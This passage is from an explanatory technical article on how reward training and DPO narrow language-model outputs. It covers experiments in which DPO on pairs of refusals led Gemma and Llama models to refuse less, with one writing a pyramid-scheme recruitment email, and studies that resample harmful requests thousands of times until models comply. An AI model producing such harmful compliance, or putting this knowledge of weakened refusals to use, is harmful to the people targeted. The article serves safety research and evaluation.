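The better output is 0.8 times as likely as the worse one at β = 0.15, 1.8 times as likely at 0.10, and about ten billion times as likely at 0.01. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a model at several values of β and found that the better output became the more likely one between 0.15 and 0.10, as the formula predicts.

### Two correct answers, one survivor

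GX-Chen and colleagues tested equal rewards using Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter model. They prompted it to choose an integer, 1 or 2, uniformly at random and write it in a fixed format. Either number in the right format earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. The reward scored each answer separately, so it could not penalise the model for always choosing the same number.

The researchers trained the model with several random seeds and several values of β between 0.001 and 0.03. Most runs reached a nearly perfect reward. All but one of the ordinary runs collapsed to a single number, usually "1", which the reference model already preferred.

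The formula explains the preference for "1" but not the loss of "2". If the reference model outputs "2" a tenth of the time, a perfectly trained model should too. GX-Chen and colleagues report that most, but not all, of the collapsed runs settled on "1". The others must have settled on "2", which is less likely than "1" under the target at every β. Something in the training process must therefore have pushed the model away from its target.

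### How training loses a rewarded answer

One candidate is the reward term itself. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study a model with a separate adjustable score for each outcome, trained with exact gradients on the average reward. The ratio between outcomes i and j then changes at the rate

d/dt log(q_i / q_j) = q_i · a_i − q_j · a_j

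Here a is the *advantage*, an outcome's reward minus the current average reward. Two correct answers have the same advantage, but each answer's update also scales with its probability, so the more common answer becomes even more likely relative to the other.

Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable. It can be slow, however, because the advantage of a correct answer shrinks as wrong answers disappear. Suppose a model starts with 30% "1", 20% "2" and 50% on a single wrong answer. Under their equations, the ratio of "1" to "2" grows from 1.5 to about 4.8 by the time the wrong answer has fallen to 1%, and to about 38 when it has fallen to 0.01%. The theorem also covers only the reward term. With a KL penalty, exact training stops changing the model only at p*, where the ratio is 1.5 again. But the penalty is weak when β is small and, as in the earlier cases, has little effect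 on rare answers, so the ratio can take very long to return to 1.5.

Random sampling also pushes the model toward one of the correct answers. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (Li, Galhotra and Cardie, 2026) simulated 300 possible responses, including two groups of correct responses that earned the same reward. With exact gradients, two groups of equal size stayed balanced. When each update used only 8, 16 or 32 sampled responses, one group got ahead by chance and the gap then widened, generally more with smaller samples.

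They also ran 900 simulations with β at 0.01 or 0.05, in some of which the second group was smaller. In 832 of the 900, the probability of one correct group fell until the model produced it less than once per batch on average. Only 2.6% of these runs recovered within the next 200 updates. For batches of 8, that threshold is a probability of 12.5%, so the group was not yet rare when those 200 updates began, but in the median run its probability then fell quickly to almost zero. This would explain how some of GX-Chen and colleagues' runs could end on the less likely number.

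As a remedy, Li and colleagues collect varied correct answers from the reference model before training, then replay any that become less likely during training. They tested this with Qwen2.5-0.5B on six mathematics benchmarks. The share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts was 44.2% before training, 45.4% after ordinary reward training and 46.9% with replay. Accuracy on a single attempt was about the same with replay (24.9%) as without it (24.8%).

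Dymetman points to a different cause, the limits of what a model can represent. With rewards of 0 and 1, lowering β moves the target toward the *filtered model*, which is the reference model with all wrong answers removed and the rest scaled up in proportion. If the reference model is right half the time, the target is already right 99.995% of the time at β = 0.1. Lowering β further hardly changes the target, but it makes any remaining error matter more than the loss of variety.

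In Dymetman's example, a model writes three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, and the result is valid if the first and last symbols match. The model's choice of last symbol depends only on the middle one, so it cannot represent the filtered model. But it can guarantee a valid result by always writing the same valid sequence. The filtered model puts about 49% of its probability on the six valid sequences other than 000, 111 and 222. The trained model put 97% on those three at β = 0.2, and 97% on 000 alone at β = 0.1.

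Like the single bell curve in the opening section, the model shows mode-seeking behaviour because it cannot fit the target. Forward KL would avoid the collapse, but the best forward-KL fit within the same family produced valid sequences only about 39% of the time, compared with 35% for the reference model.

Limited capacity is an unlikely explanation for the "1 or 2" result, since a language model can easily learn any ratio between two one-token answers. The growing lead of the more common answer, together with chance in sampling, fits the result better. Capacity may matter more for long answers that have to satisfy many conditions at once, but even there it need not be the only cause. When Dymetman used a model that could represent the target, it still collapsed at small β, because the early push towards valid answers left it producing almost a single sequence. Starting from a model already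 trained at a moderate β greatly reduced this collapse. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) lists other possible causes, including the limits that training algorithms place on each update, and argues that accumulated variance degrades the target itself over long runs.

### Changing the reward to keep both answers

If the target favours one good answer over another, a developer can correct the reward. GX-Chen and colleagues' method, *Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation* (MARA), first sets a threshold τ for a good answer. In each batch, it picks as an anchor, z, the good answer that the reference model finds most likely. Every good answer y then receives the reward

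R(z) + β log [ q_ref(z) / q_ref(y) ]

and the other rewards stay the same. Substituting this into the formula for p* cancels q_ref(y), so all good answers have the same probability in the new target. The correction can be tiny. If the reference model says "1" nine times as often as "2" and β is 0.01, the reward for "2" rises from 1 to 1.022.

In many of the "1 or 2" runs with MARA, the model learned to give the two numbers about equally often and still learned the right format. Only the reward had changed, so the original collapse did not happen because the model couldn't represent both answers. The extra reward may also help during training by offsetting the more common answer's lead before the other answer disappears.

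The results were more mixed on open-ended questions. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on real user prompts with a reward model, and compared MARA with two standard algorithms, GRPO and RLOO. They tried MARA with a reverse-KL penalty and with a forward-KL one. "New reward" below is the score from a reward model not used in training, and "distinct answers" is the number of functionally different answers out of ten generated.

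| Model | Training reward | New reward | Word variety | Semantic variety | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA did not improve semantic variety, which fell below the original model's level under every method. Its training reward was also slightly lower than RLOO's. The standard errors on the count of distinct answers are about 0.25, so only the forward-KL version shows a clear gain in that count.

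GX-Chen and colleagues also applied MARA to models that design drug molecules. With 10,000 evaluations of the reward, it found 6,834 different high-scoring molecules on one task, compared with 6,569 for the usual method. MARA did not consistently improve two measures of structural variety, and on the same task it found 59 clearly separate structural groups, compared with 67 for the usual method. MARA equalises the probabilities of individual outputs, many of which can be minor variations on one idea.

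Sinha and colleagues instead divide the reward by the share of sampled answers that reached the same outcome. If six of eight samples say "1" and two say "2", each "1" receives 1.33 and each "2" receives 4, so both numbers receive the same total reward. On three reasoning tasks with many valid solutions, the share of solutions that the trained model could produce rose from 16% to 44%, from 32% to 90% and from 10% to 61%. The method needs a rule for which outputs count as the same outcome, which is simple for numbers but much harder for essays.

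Their drug-design results are harder to interpret. On one task, the standard method found about one good molecule in 5,000 evaluations. GX-Chen and colleagues needed about 1,400 evaluations to find 100, using a task and method with the same names. The settings must have differed, and a weak baseline makes the improvement look larger.

Reward training can narrow image models too. In *TMPO*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a small diffusion model on a mixture of Gaussians and found that it collapsed to one high-reward mode even with a KL penalty. Their method generates a group of images for each prompt and trains the model to move the images' relative probabilities towards proportions set by their rewards. On the image model FLUX.1-dev, this increased variety by an average of 9.1% over the best earlier methods. The method still learns only from images the model generates, so it would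 not help recover a mode that has stopped appearing.

### Why a forward-KL penalty is not forward-KL training

Since forward KL is mode-covering, one might expect to preserve variety by replacing the penalty KL(q || q_ref) with KL(q_ref || q). GX-Chen and colleagues show that this changes the target to

p_fwd(y) = β q_ref(y) / (Λ − R(y))

where Λ is a number larger than the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. The formula assumes that the reference model can already produce the best-rewarded answers. For two answers with equal rewards, the ratio is again q_ref(a)/q_ref(b), exactly as with the reverse penalty. Reversing the penalty therefore does nothing to favour the rarer of two correct answers.

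The penalty also does not turn the whole objective into a forward KL. Forward-KL training moves the model towards a fixed distribution, which determines each answer's weight. In the penalised objective, the reward term still weights each answer by the model's probability of giving it. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that no fixed target has a forward KL with the same gradient as the penalised objective, except in trivial cases such as a constant reward. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), the later conference version of their paper, states more generally that the penalty determines both the shape of the target and the divergence that training implicitly minimises.

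True forward-KL training towards p* would be supervised training on answers drawn from p*. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) calls sampling from p* intractable, which is true for many rewards but too strong for simple right-or-wrong ones. With those, a developer can sample from the reference model and keep only the correct answers, which are exact samples from the filtered model. This takes two attempts per example on average if the reference model is right half the time, but a million if it is right once in a million.

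The penalty in the code may also differ from the one in the equation. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) examines how training programs estimate the reverse KL from samples. GRPO usually adds one such estimate directly to the loss. The estimate is correct on average, but its gradient is not, because the program ignores how changing the model changes which answers it samples. The paper's formula implies that the average update is that of a forward KL at each token, measured on text the model wrote. Another common estimate, used in the same way, has an average gradient of zero and so provides no penalty on average.

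Shah and colleagues found that versions with correct gradients produced models that did better on the training subject and on others. Anyone using the target formula to make predictions needs to know which version a developer ran.

### Full support and negligible probability

One objection to the whole account is that a KL penalty makes collapse impossible. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, train one model to write subtly wrong reasoning steps and another to detect them. The first model has to keep producing varied mistakes, and they offer a proof that it will. The reference model gives every output some probability, and p* multiplies that probability by an exponential, which is never zero. So p* also gives every output some probability, and they conclude that the first model cannot collapse to a small set of outputs.

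The proof is correct, but it rules out only probabilities of exactly zero. In the example with a reward gap of 0.1 and β = 0.001, the worse answer has a probability of about 4 × 10^−44. A computer drawing a billion answers a second since the Big Bang would have drawn about 4 × 10^26 and would almost certainly never have seen it. Juneja and colleagues note that the target concentrates on the best-rewarded outputs as the penalty approaches zero. Whether a model keeps its variety therefore depends on how large β is relative to the reward gaps.

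They also add a bonus for entropy, a measure of how spread out the model's answers are, and this does change the ratios. With a bonus of strength η, GX-Chen and colleagues derive a target proportional to

q_ref(y)^(β/(β+η)) · exp( R(y)/(β+η) )

When η equals β, a reference ratio of 9 to 1 between two equally rewarded answers becomes 3 to 1. The bonus also evens out the reference model's probabilities among bad answers, which makes nonsense more likely relative to coherent text. A large bonus can therefore restore unwanted variety.

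### Where current models lose variety

The experiments so far each change one part of training, but a released chatbot has usually gone through several stages. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured variety after each stage in Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released the intermediate versions. They generated 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and compared the answers' meanings. The "Think" models learned from long worked solutions and the "Instruct" models from a broader set of examples. Both then went through preference tuning (training on pairs of better and worse answers) and reward training.

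The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the original model's variety.

| Model line | Supervised finetuning | Preference tuning | Reward training | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reward training only | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The largest losses of variety came from supervised finetuning, which minimises forward KL. The Think models had learned from the solutions of two other models, so a mode-covering objective had few modes to cover. The Instruct line started from the finetuned Think model and regained some variety from its broader data. This suggests that the choice of examples mattered more than the direction of the divergence, although the two lines differ in several ways besides the number of sources, which confounds the comparison.

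Reward training may have removed little variety in the last row simply because it changed these models very little. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they were right on 49% to 61% of single attempts, compared with 56% for the original model and 93% for the finished Think model. In the Instruct line, reward training started from a much more capable model and removed 37% of the original variety on the same problems. The Think line's reward training had no KL penalty, so the formula for p* does not apply to it.

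Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues excluded these by measuring variety again among correct answers only. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the loss remained, so most of it was a narrowing among correct answers. On a set of short programming tasks, only 38% remained. On questions about contested values, which often have no single correct answer, the Think models lost 78% of their variety.

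### Suppressing a harmful answer

The same formula gives a prediction for safety. Suppose the reference model gives a harmful answer to some prompt 10% of the time, the reward for that answer is 1 lower than for a safe one, and β is 0.1. Its probability in the target is

0.1 · e^(−10) / (0.9 + 0.1 · e^(−10)) ≈ 0.000005

or about 5 in a million. That is a reduction by a factor of about 20,000, but it applies only to harmful answers that the reward recognises as harmful. If the reward treats them like safe ones, their share stays at 10%.

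Most real rewards would fall in between. The table keeps the 10% starting point and varies what the reward detects. In the last three rows, the reward misses one harmful answer in ten, for example because the answer uses technical language that the reward model does not classify as dangerous.

| Reward for harmful answers, relative to safe ones | β | Harmful share in the target |
|---|---|---|
| All 1 lower | 0.1 | 0.0005% |
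| Nine tenths 1 lower, the rest equal | 0.1 | 1.1% |
| Nine tenths 1 lower, the rest 0.2 higher | 0.1 | 7.6% |
| Nine tenths 1 lower, the rest 0.2 higher | 0.05 | 38% |

If the reward misses a tenth of the harmful answers, the final share of harmful answers is about 2,000 times larger than in the first row. If it also gives slightly higher scores to the answers it misses, perhaps because they are more detailed, weakening the penalty by lowering β makes the model less safe. A test that counted only recognisable harm would show the model becoming safer, because that kind of harm becomes rarer as β falls.

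With a forward-KL penalty of the same strength, the harmful share in the first row would be 0.9% instead of 0.0005%, because the target probability falls only in inverse proportion to the reward gap. This penalty preserves rare answers, whether useful or harmful. Common versions of GRPO behave more like a forward penalty, so a developer who relied on the usual formula could greatly overestimate how much training will suppress a harmful answer.

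Methods that restore variety depend even more on a good reward. Suppose the reward fails to penalize a harmful answer and scores it the same as a safe one. The harmful answer has a reference probability of one in 10,000, and the safe answer has a reference probability of one half. The target of ordinary reward training keeps the safe answer 5,000 times as likely as the harmful one. MARA's target makes them equally likely if both count as good, although in practice the model would have to sample the harmful answer before MARA could reward it.

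For a given reward gap and β, the reward multiplies the odds of a harmful answer by a fixed factor, here e^(−10), or about 1/22,000. If a prompt raised the reference model's odds of giving the harmful answer to 22,000 to 1, the two answers would be equally likely in the target distribution. This assumes that training covered such prompts and that the harmful answer still received a lower reward. The objective sets no target for unfamiliar prompts, and the model may give a default response to them.

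Training may also stop well short of the target. A harmful answer with a probability of 5 in a million appears about once in 200,000 samples, so training almost never samples it and does little to make it rarer. The actual rate could remain far higher than the formula predicts, and only very large samples would reveal it. When a safe answer and an unrecognised harmful one earn the same reward and start out about equally common, simulations by Li and colleagues suggest that chance could decide which survives. Two models trained with the same data and settings could then behave very differently on that prompt, so a safety test of one would be weak evidence about the other.

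## Preference tuning that makes a model refuse less often

Reward training scores answers that the model itself produces, so a harmful answer can lose probability whenever the model gives it. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) instead uses a fixed list of response pairs and scores nothing outside that list. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, used DPO to train two chatbots to refuse harmful requests, but both refused less often afterwards. Probability had moved from the refusals in the training pairs to harmful answers, although most of the pairs contained no harmful answer.

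### A loss that depends only on a gap

Each training example consists of a prompt, a preferred response y⁺ and a dispreferred response y⁻. A common assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that a person prefers a to b with probability σ(R(a) − R(b)), where R is a hidden reward and σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, combined this with the formula for the target distribution p* of reward training. Solving that formula for the reward gives

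R(y) = β log [ p*(y) / q_ref(y) ] + β log Z

Z again cancels in the difference between two rewards. Putting the model q in place of p* gives a loss that needs no separate reward model:

L = −log σ( β log [ q(y⁺) / q_ref(y⁺) ] − β log [ q(y⁻) / q_ref(y⁻) ] )

DPO would reach the same target as reward training if it had a flexible model and enough comparisons between all possible responses. With a limited set of comparisons, many different distributions fit equally well, because the loss depends on the model only through the ratio q(y⁺)/q(y⁻). For example, making both responses a thousand times less likely leaves the loss unchanged. The loss can even fall while preferred responses lose probability, which Razin and colleagues call *likelihood displacement*.

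Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, "No", "Never" and "Yes", and the only training pair prefers "No" to "Never". Suppose also that the network can adjust only one number, which controls how negative its answers are. Lowering it by 1 changes the score of "No" by −1, of "Never" by −2 and of "Yes" by +1. The network can widen the gap between "No" and "Never" only by becoming less negative. With β = 0.1, this happens:

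| Adjustment | "No" | "Never" | "Yes" | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0% | 30.0% | 10.0% | 0.693 |
| −1 | 41.4% | 7.6% | 51.0% | 0.644 |
| −2 | 9.8% | 0.7% | 89.5% | 0.598 |

If each answer had its own adjustable score, training would raise the score of "No", lower the score of "Never" by the same amount and leave the score of "Yes" unchanged. At a loss of 0.598, the model would output "No" 88.6% of the time and "Yes" 5.4%. The two models have the same loss but nearly opposite behaviour, and they differ only in what the network shares between answers. Razin and colleagues prove that, for a single prompt with one-word answers, the preferred answer's probability never falls if training cannot change the network's internal representation of the prompt.

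The KL penalty in reward training would distinguish the two outcomes, because the divergence from the reference model is 1.76 nats for the model that outputs "Yes" and 0.22 nats for the other. DPO is derived from an objective with this penalty, but its loss uses the reference model's probabilities for only the two listed answers.

### Preferring "No" to "Never"

Razin and colleagues ran nearly this experiment on real models. Each prompt asked whether the model would say a given statement, and the answer was a single word. After brief supervised training, they applied DPO to one prompt for 100 steps. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell on average from 0.85 to 0.01 at its steepest drop. By step 5, the probability of "Yes" had risen by an average of 0.40.

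That gain did not last. By step 25, nearly all the probability had moved to "no" and "No" with a space in front, which mean the same as the preferred answer. Stopping training at step 5 would therefore have produced a much worse model than continuing, even though the loss fell throughout. The size of the drop in the preferred answer's probability is also a poor guide to harm. Llama-3-8B lost the most when trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", with the probability of "Yes" falling from 0.99 to 0.03, but that probability went to other spellings of "yes". Razin and colleagues call such displacement *benign*, and *catastrophic* when the responses that gain probability are much worse than the preferred one.

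The explanation resembles the three-answer example, except that the model has many adjustable numbers instead of one. A language model turns the prompt into a list of numbers, h, called a hidden embedding. It scores each possible next word by the inner product of h with that word's vector, W. Training on a pair moves h in the direction W(y⁺) − W(y⁻), where y⁺ is the preferred word and y⁻ is the rejected one. The scores of other words rise or fall according to how well their vectors align with this difference. Because "No" and "Never" have much in common, subtracting one vector from the other can remove most of what makes "No" a negative answer. In all six combinations of model and word pair that the researchers examined, the difference had a larger component perpendicular to the preferred word's vector than along it.

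For longer responses, they derived a similarity measure called the *centred hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) score:

CHES = ⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ − ‖H⁺‖²

H⁺ is the sum of the hidden embeddings across the preferred response, H⁻ is the same sum for the dispreferred response, and the angle brackets denote an inner product. Two identical responses score zero, and two with perpendicular sums score well below zero. Higher scores should mean more displacement. To test this, the researchers ranked the pairs in two public preference datasets by score, took groups of 512 pairs at five points in each ranking, and trained a separate model on each group. On UltraFeedback, groups with higher scores always showed more displacement, and preferred responses gained probability in the groups with low scores. Neither the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other nor the similarity of their final embeddings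 predicted displacement.

### Choosing between two refusals

For the safety experiment, Razin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on unsafe requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark, most of which the models already refused. Each model wrote two responses to every request. A refusal counted as better than compliance, and a reward model broke ties. For more than 70% of the requests, both responses were refusals, so most of the training taught the model to prefer one refusal to another.

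The refusal rate on the training requests fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on held-out requests. In one example, Llama had written two almost identical refusals to help recruit retired women into a pyramid scheme. After training, it wrote the recruitment email. The failure occurred on prompts used in training, so unfamiliar inputs did not cause it. Choosing between the two refusals at random gave similar results, so the failure did not depend on the quality of the tie-breaking either.

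The researchers tried three remedies. The table shows the average change in the log-probability of the preferred responses, in nats.

| Training | Gemma | Llama | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on the original pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| The same, plus a likelihood term for preferred responses | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs, each a refusal and a compliant answer | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |
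| DPO on the 5% of original pairs with the lowest similarity | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose |

The similarity measure in the last row is a length-corrected version of CHES. There, the preferred refusals became many orders of magnitude less likely, but the models refused more often because they gave other refusals instead. Anyone tracking the probability of the preferred response would have wrongly concluded that the models were refusing less often.

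Some of these comparisons are uneven. The run on human-labelled pairs used one-fifth the learning rate of the others, and the filtered set had only about 18 pairs. Training on so little data could explain why refusals did not fall, but not why they rose. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs also avoided the drop in refusals, but keeping more brought it back.

### Sampling from the current model

The pairs in this experiment came from the models' own outputs, but the researchers drew them only once, before training. An alternative, called *on-policy* sampling, is to keep drawing new pairs from the model as it changes. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested a version of DPO that samples several responses from the current model, ranks them with a reward model and trains on the resulting pairs. In small artificial problems,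 this version learned faster than DPO with fixed pairs and found better solutions.

The three-answer example shows how drawing fresh pairs could limit displacement. Once the probability of "Yes" reaches 51%, about half of those pairs contain "Yes" and a negative answer. If the reward model scores the negative answer higher, training on each of these pairs lowers the probability of "Yes". A fixed list containing only "No" and "Never" can't provide that correction.

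On-policy sampling also avoids pushing down responses that the model would hardly ever write. Ren and Sutherland (2024) show in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* that pushing down such responses has a side effect they call *squeezing*. Suppose three answers have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, each with its own score, and one large update pushes down only the last. The probabilities become 95.6%, 4.3% and 0.2%. The middle answer loses more than half its probability although the update did not target it, and the most likely answer gains. With one-word answers, DPO's upward push on the preferred answer cancels this effect on the others. When responses are longer, the preferred and rejected ones diverge after a few words, and from there the upward push no longer cancels the effect.

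Tajwar and colleagues class DPO as mode-seeking, like on-policy reinforcement learning, although it does not minimise a reverse KL. The probability that DPO takes from dispreferred responses goes disproportionately to the responses that were already most likely. This tendency cannot explain the OLMo result, in which "No" was the most likely answer and lost nearly all its probability. The overlap between the words' vectors mattered more in that case than the mode-seeking tendency.

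The correction from fresh samples depends on the reward model, which usually also learns from a limited set of comparisons. In a toy problem with eight prompts and eight responses, *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) found that DPO raised the probability of one response outside the training pairs from 0.11 to 0.23. The learned reward model also gave high scores to some responses that its data did not cover. On-policy methods are also limited to learning from what the model produces, as the survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) points out, so they share reward training's weakness against very rare harmful answers.

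Fresh sampling doesn't rule out displacement among correct answers either. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) found that under GRPO, which is also on-policy, the probability of correct answers often rose only slightly or fell. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) describes more severe displacement in models that use search tools. In one run, the probability of correct responses dropped sharply after step 120, the gradients exploded and training collapsed.

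### Harmless displacement and attempts to prevent it

Developers have used DPO successfully on many models, so displacement is often harmless, which Razin and colleagues do not dispute. It also does not always occur. Tajwar and colleagues found that preferred responses became less likely in a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on AlpacaFarm but more likely in Mistral-7B trained on UltraFeedback. They attribute the difference to UltraFeedback's examples, which often pair a strong model's response with a weaker model's, and to the larger model's capacity to distinguish the two.

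Keeping the preferred response likely can even make a model worse. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) trained models of 7 and 35 billion parameters with DPO and two related methods. Models that gave the preferred responses a higher probability recalled facts better but did not reliably write better answers. A slightly lower probability tended to make outputs more varied and improve performance on new prompts. They measured quality by a reward model's scores on general tasks, so the result does not show that a similar drop in probability is safe when the preferred response is a refusal.

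Some improvements require a model to produce better responses than those in its training pairs. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs written entirely by weaker models. The model's accuracy on GSM8K rose by 5.5 points, even though the preferred responses came from a model that was worse at school mathematics. The paper did not track displacement, but a model that only made the preferred responses more likely would probably not have improved.

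Researchers who do want to prevent displacement have mostly changed the loss. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) tracked the combined probability of the two responses in each pair, which fell steadily under DPO and stayed high under the paper's bounded version. The paper interprets the fall as a sign that irrelevant or inconsistent outputs were becoming more likely, but the two responses can also lose probability to good paraphrases, as happened in the filtered refusal experiment. *DPO-Shift* (2025) raises the probability of preferred responses but narrows the gap between them and the dispreferred ones. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) starts from a different divergence than DPO, and *ACPO* (2026) adapts the loss for models that take both images and text.

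*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that training on one pair changes the probability of related responses in other pairs, so a preferred response can lose probability because of examples that do not contain it. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces squeezing to directions in which the loss curves steeply and proposes an optimiser that limits this curvature. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still treats displacement as a critical problem and uses pairs of very similar responses only as rough comparisons, without pushing the two responses' probabilities apart.

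### Finding out where the probability went

A developer can partly predict displacement before training by computing CHES scores, which takes one pass of the model over the dataset. Pairs of two refusals or two compliant answers tend to score high, and training on either kind of pair alone lowered refusal rates. The scores predict how much probability preferred responses will lose, but not which responses will gain it. For one-word answers, a developer can also predict which answers will gain probability from the word vectors, but Razin and colleagues leave the question open for whole responses.

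The usual training measures do not show which response gains probability. In the three-answer example, the loss falls at every step, and *preference accuracy*, the share of pairs in which the preferred response has gained probability relative to the dispreferred one, is 100% from the first adjustment on. Both measures would look just as good if "No" had gained the probability instead of "Yes". Shi and colleagues propose a better warning sign. If preferred responses are losing probability and probability also becomes less evenly spread among the model's ten most likely next words, other words are probably taking over. But this would happen whether the word taking over was "Yes" or a different spelling of "no".

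The most direct way to detect a drop in refusals is to generate responses to the same prompts before, during and after training, and count how many refuse, comply or do something else. On the SORRY-Bench requests, a few hundred responses would have been enough to reveal Llama's 41-point drop. Detecting rarer harmful outputs would take far larger samples. The prompts should include those for which every training pair contained two acceptable responses, because such pairs provide no information about unacceptable ones.

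## Safety-tuned chat models asked the same question ten thousand times

A few hundred responses were enough to show that preference tuning had lowered Llama's refusal rate by 41 points, but a sample that small would rarely reveal a harmful answer that a model gives once in 10,000 attempts. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five safety-tuned chat models 10,000 times each to find out how common such answers are. The requests came from the StrongREJECT safety benchmark and contained no *jailbreak* (wording designed to get round a model's safety training).

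The models generated these answers by sampling at temperature 1, which draws each token with the probability the model gives it. For comparison, each model also generated one *greedy* answer per request, always taking the most probable next token. A separate judge model scored every answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and the researchers counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful. The table shows the share of requests that received at least one harmful answer.

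| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Olmo, the safest of the five, went from one request to 56. All five are open models much smaller than those behind the main commercial chatbots, so the percentages may not hold for larger systems.

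The columns differ in decoding method as well as in the number of answers. If a model refuses a request 90% of the time and complies 10% of the time, its greedy answer will normally be a refusal, because greedy decoding picks the most probable word at each step. This makes it a mode-seeking setting applied after training. Top-p sampling, described in the opening section, lies between greedy decoding and sampling at temperature 1, and would remove some of the unlikely first words that lead to compliance. The figures for temperature 1 may therefore overstate the risk in a product that excludes unlikely words.

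If each answer to a request has a probability p of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With n = 10,000, the chance of seeing at least one harmful answer is 63% when p is one in 10,000 and 95% when p is three in 10,000. A request that produced no harmful answer in 10,000 attempts could therefore have a risk of about three in 10,000 per attempt. The last column also counts a request that draws one harmful answer the same as a request that draws 5,000.

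### A safety ranking that reverses

With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B. After about 1,000 samples per request, the order reversed.

A model that gives fewer harmful answers when each request is asked once can fail on more requests when each is asked many times. This can happen when one model concentrates its risk on a few requests and the other spreads it thinly over many. Suppose model A has a one in five chance of answering harmfully on 5% of requests, and model B has a one in a thousand chance on 60% of requests. Neither answers any other request harmfully. If each request is asked once, about 1% of A's answers and 0.06% of B's are harmful. If each is asked 10,000 times, A gives at least one harmful answer to about 5% of requests and B to about 60%. These percentages are equal at about 87 attempts per request.

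B produces about 17 times fewer harmful answers when people ask only once, but A is safer for most requests when someone can keep asking until an answer suits them. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that the success rate of one attempt and that of the best of many attempts are different quantities, and that comparing them is like comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. In the paper's tests of 100 harmful prompts at several temperatures, the average success rate of a single attempt stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, so a developer who tracked only that average would miss large changes in the success rates of individual prompts.

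### False alarms among millions of answers

Each model wrote more than three million answers, so even a very accurate judge would make many mistakes. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, a request whose 10,000 answers are all harmless still has a 63% chance of at least one flag. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, at least one flag is practically certain. An ordinary validation set of a few hundred answers could not detect either error rate.

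*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) raises doubts about this judge. People labelled 6,642 answers that the StrongREJECT judge had scored above 0.5, effectively the cut-off that Angell and colleagues used, and found only 1,437 (about 22%) harmful. The labellers counted an answer as harmful even if it complied only partially or gave instructions that would not work in practice. However, most of the answers came from jailbreak attacks, which often produce garbled text that judges handle badly, so the 22% may be too low for plain requests like those in the table.

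The table limits how much a uniform judging error could explain. If the judge wrongly flagged harmless answers at the same rate for every model and request, that rate could be at most about one in 50,000, because a higher rate would by itself have flagged more than 17.9% of Olmo's requests. False flags at that rate would account for only about 18 of Llama-3.1-8B's 74 percentage points. But style affects judges' verdicts, and one model's refusals may look more like compliance than another's. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that such differences can distort comparisons between models, so the ranking is less certain than the general finding that repeated sampling uncovers harmful answers.

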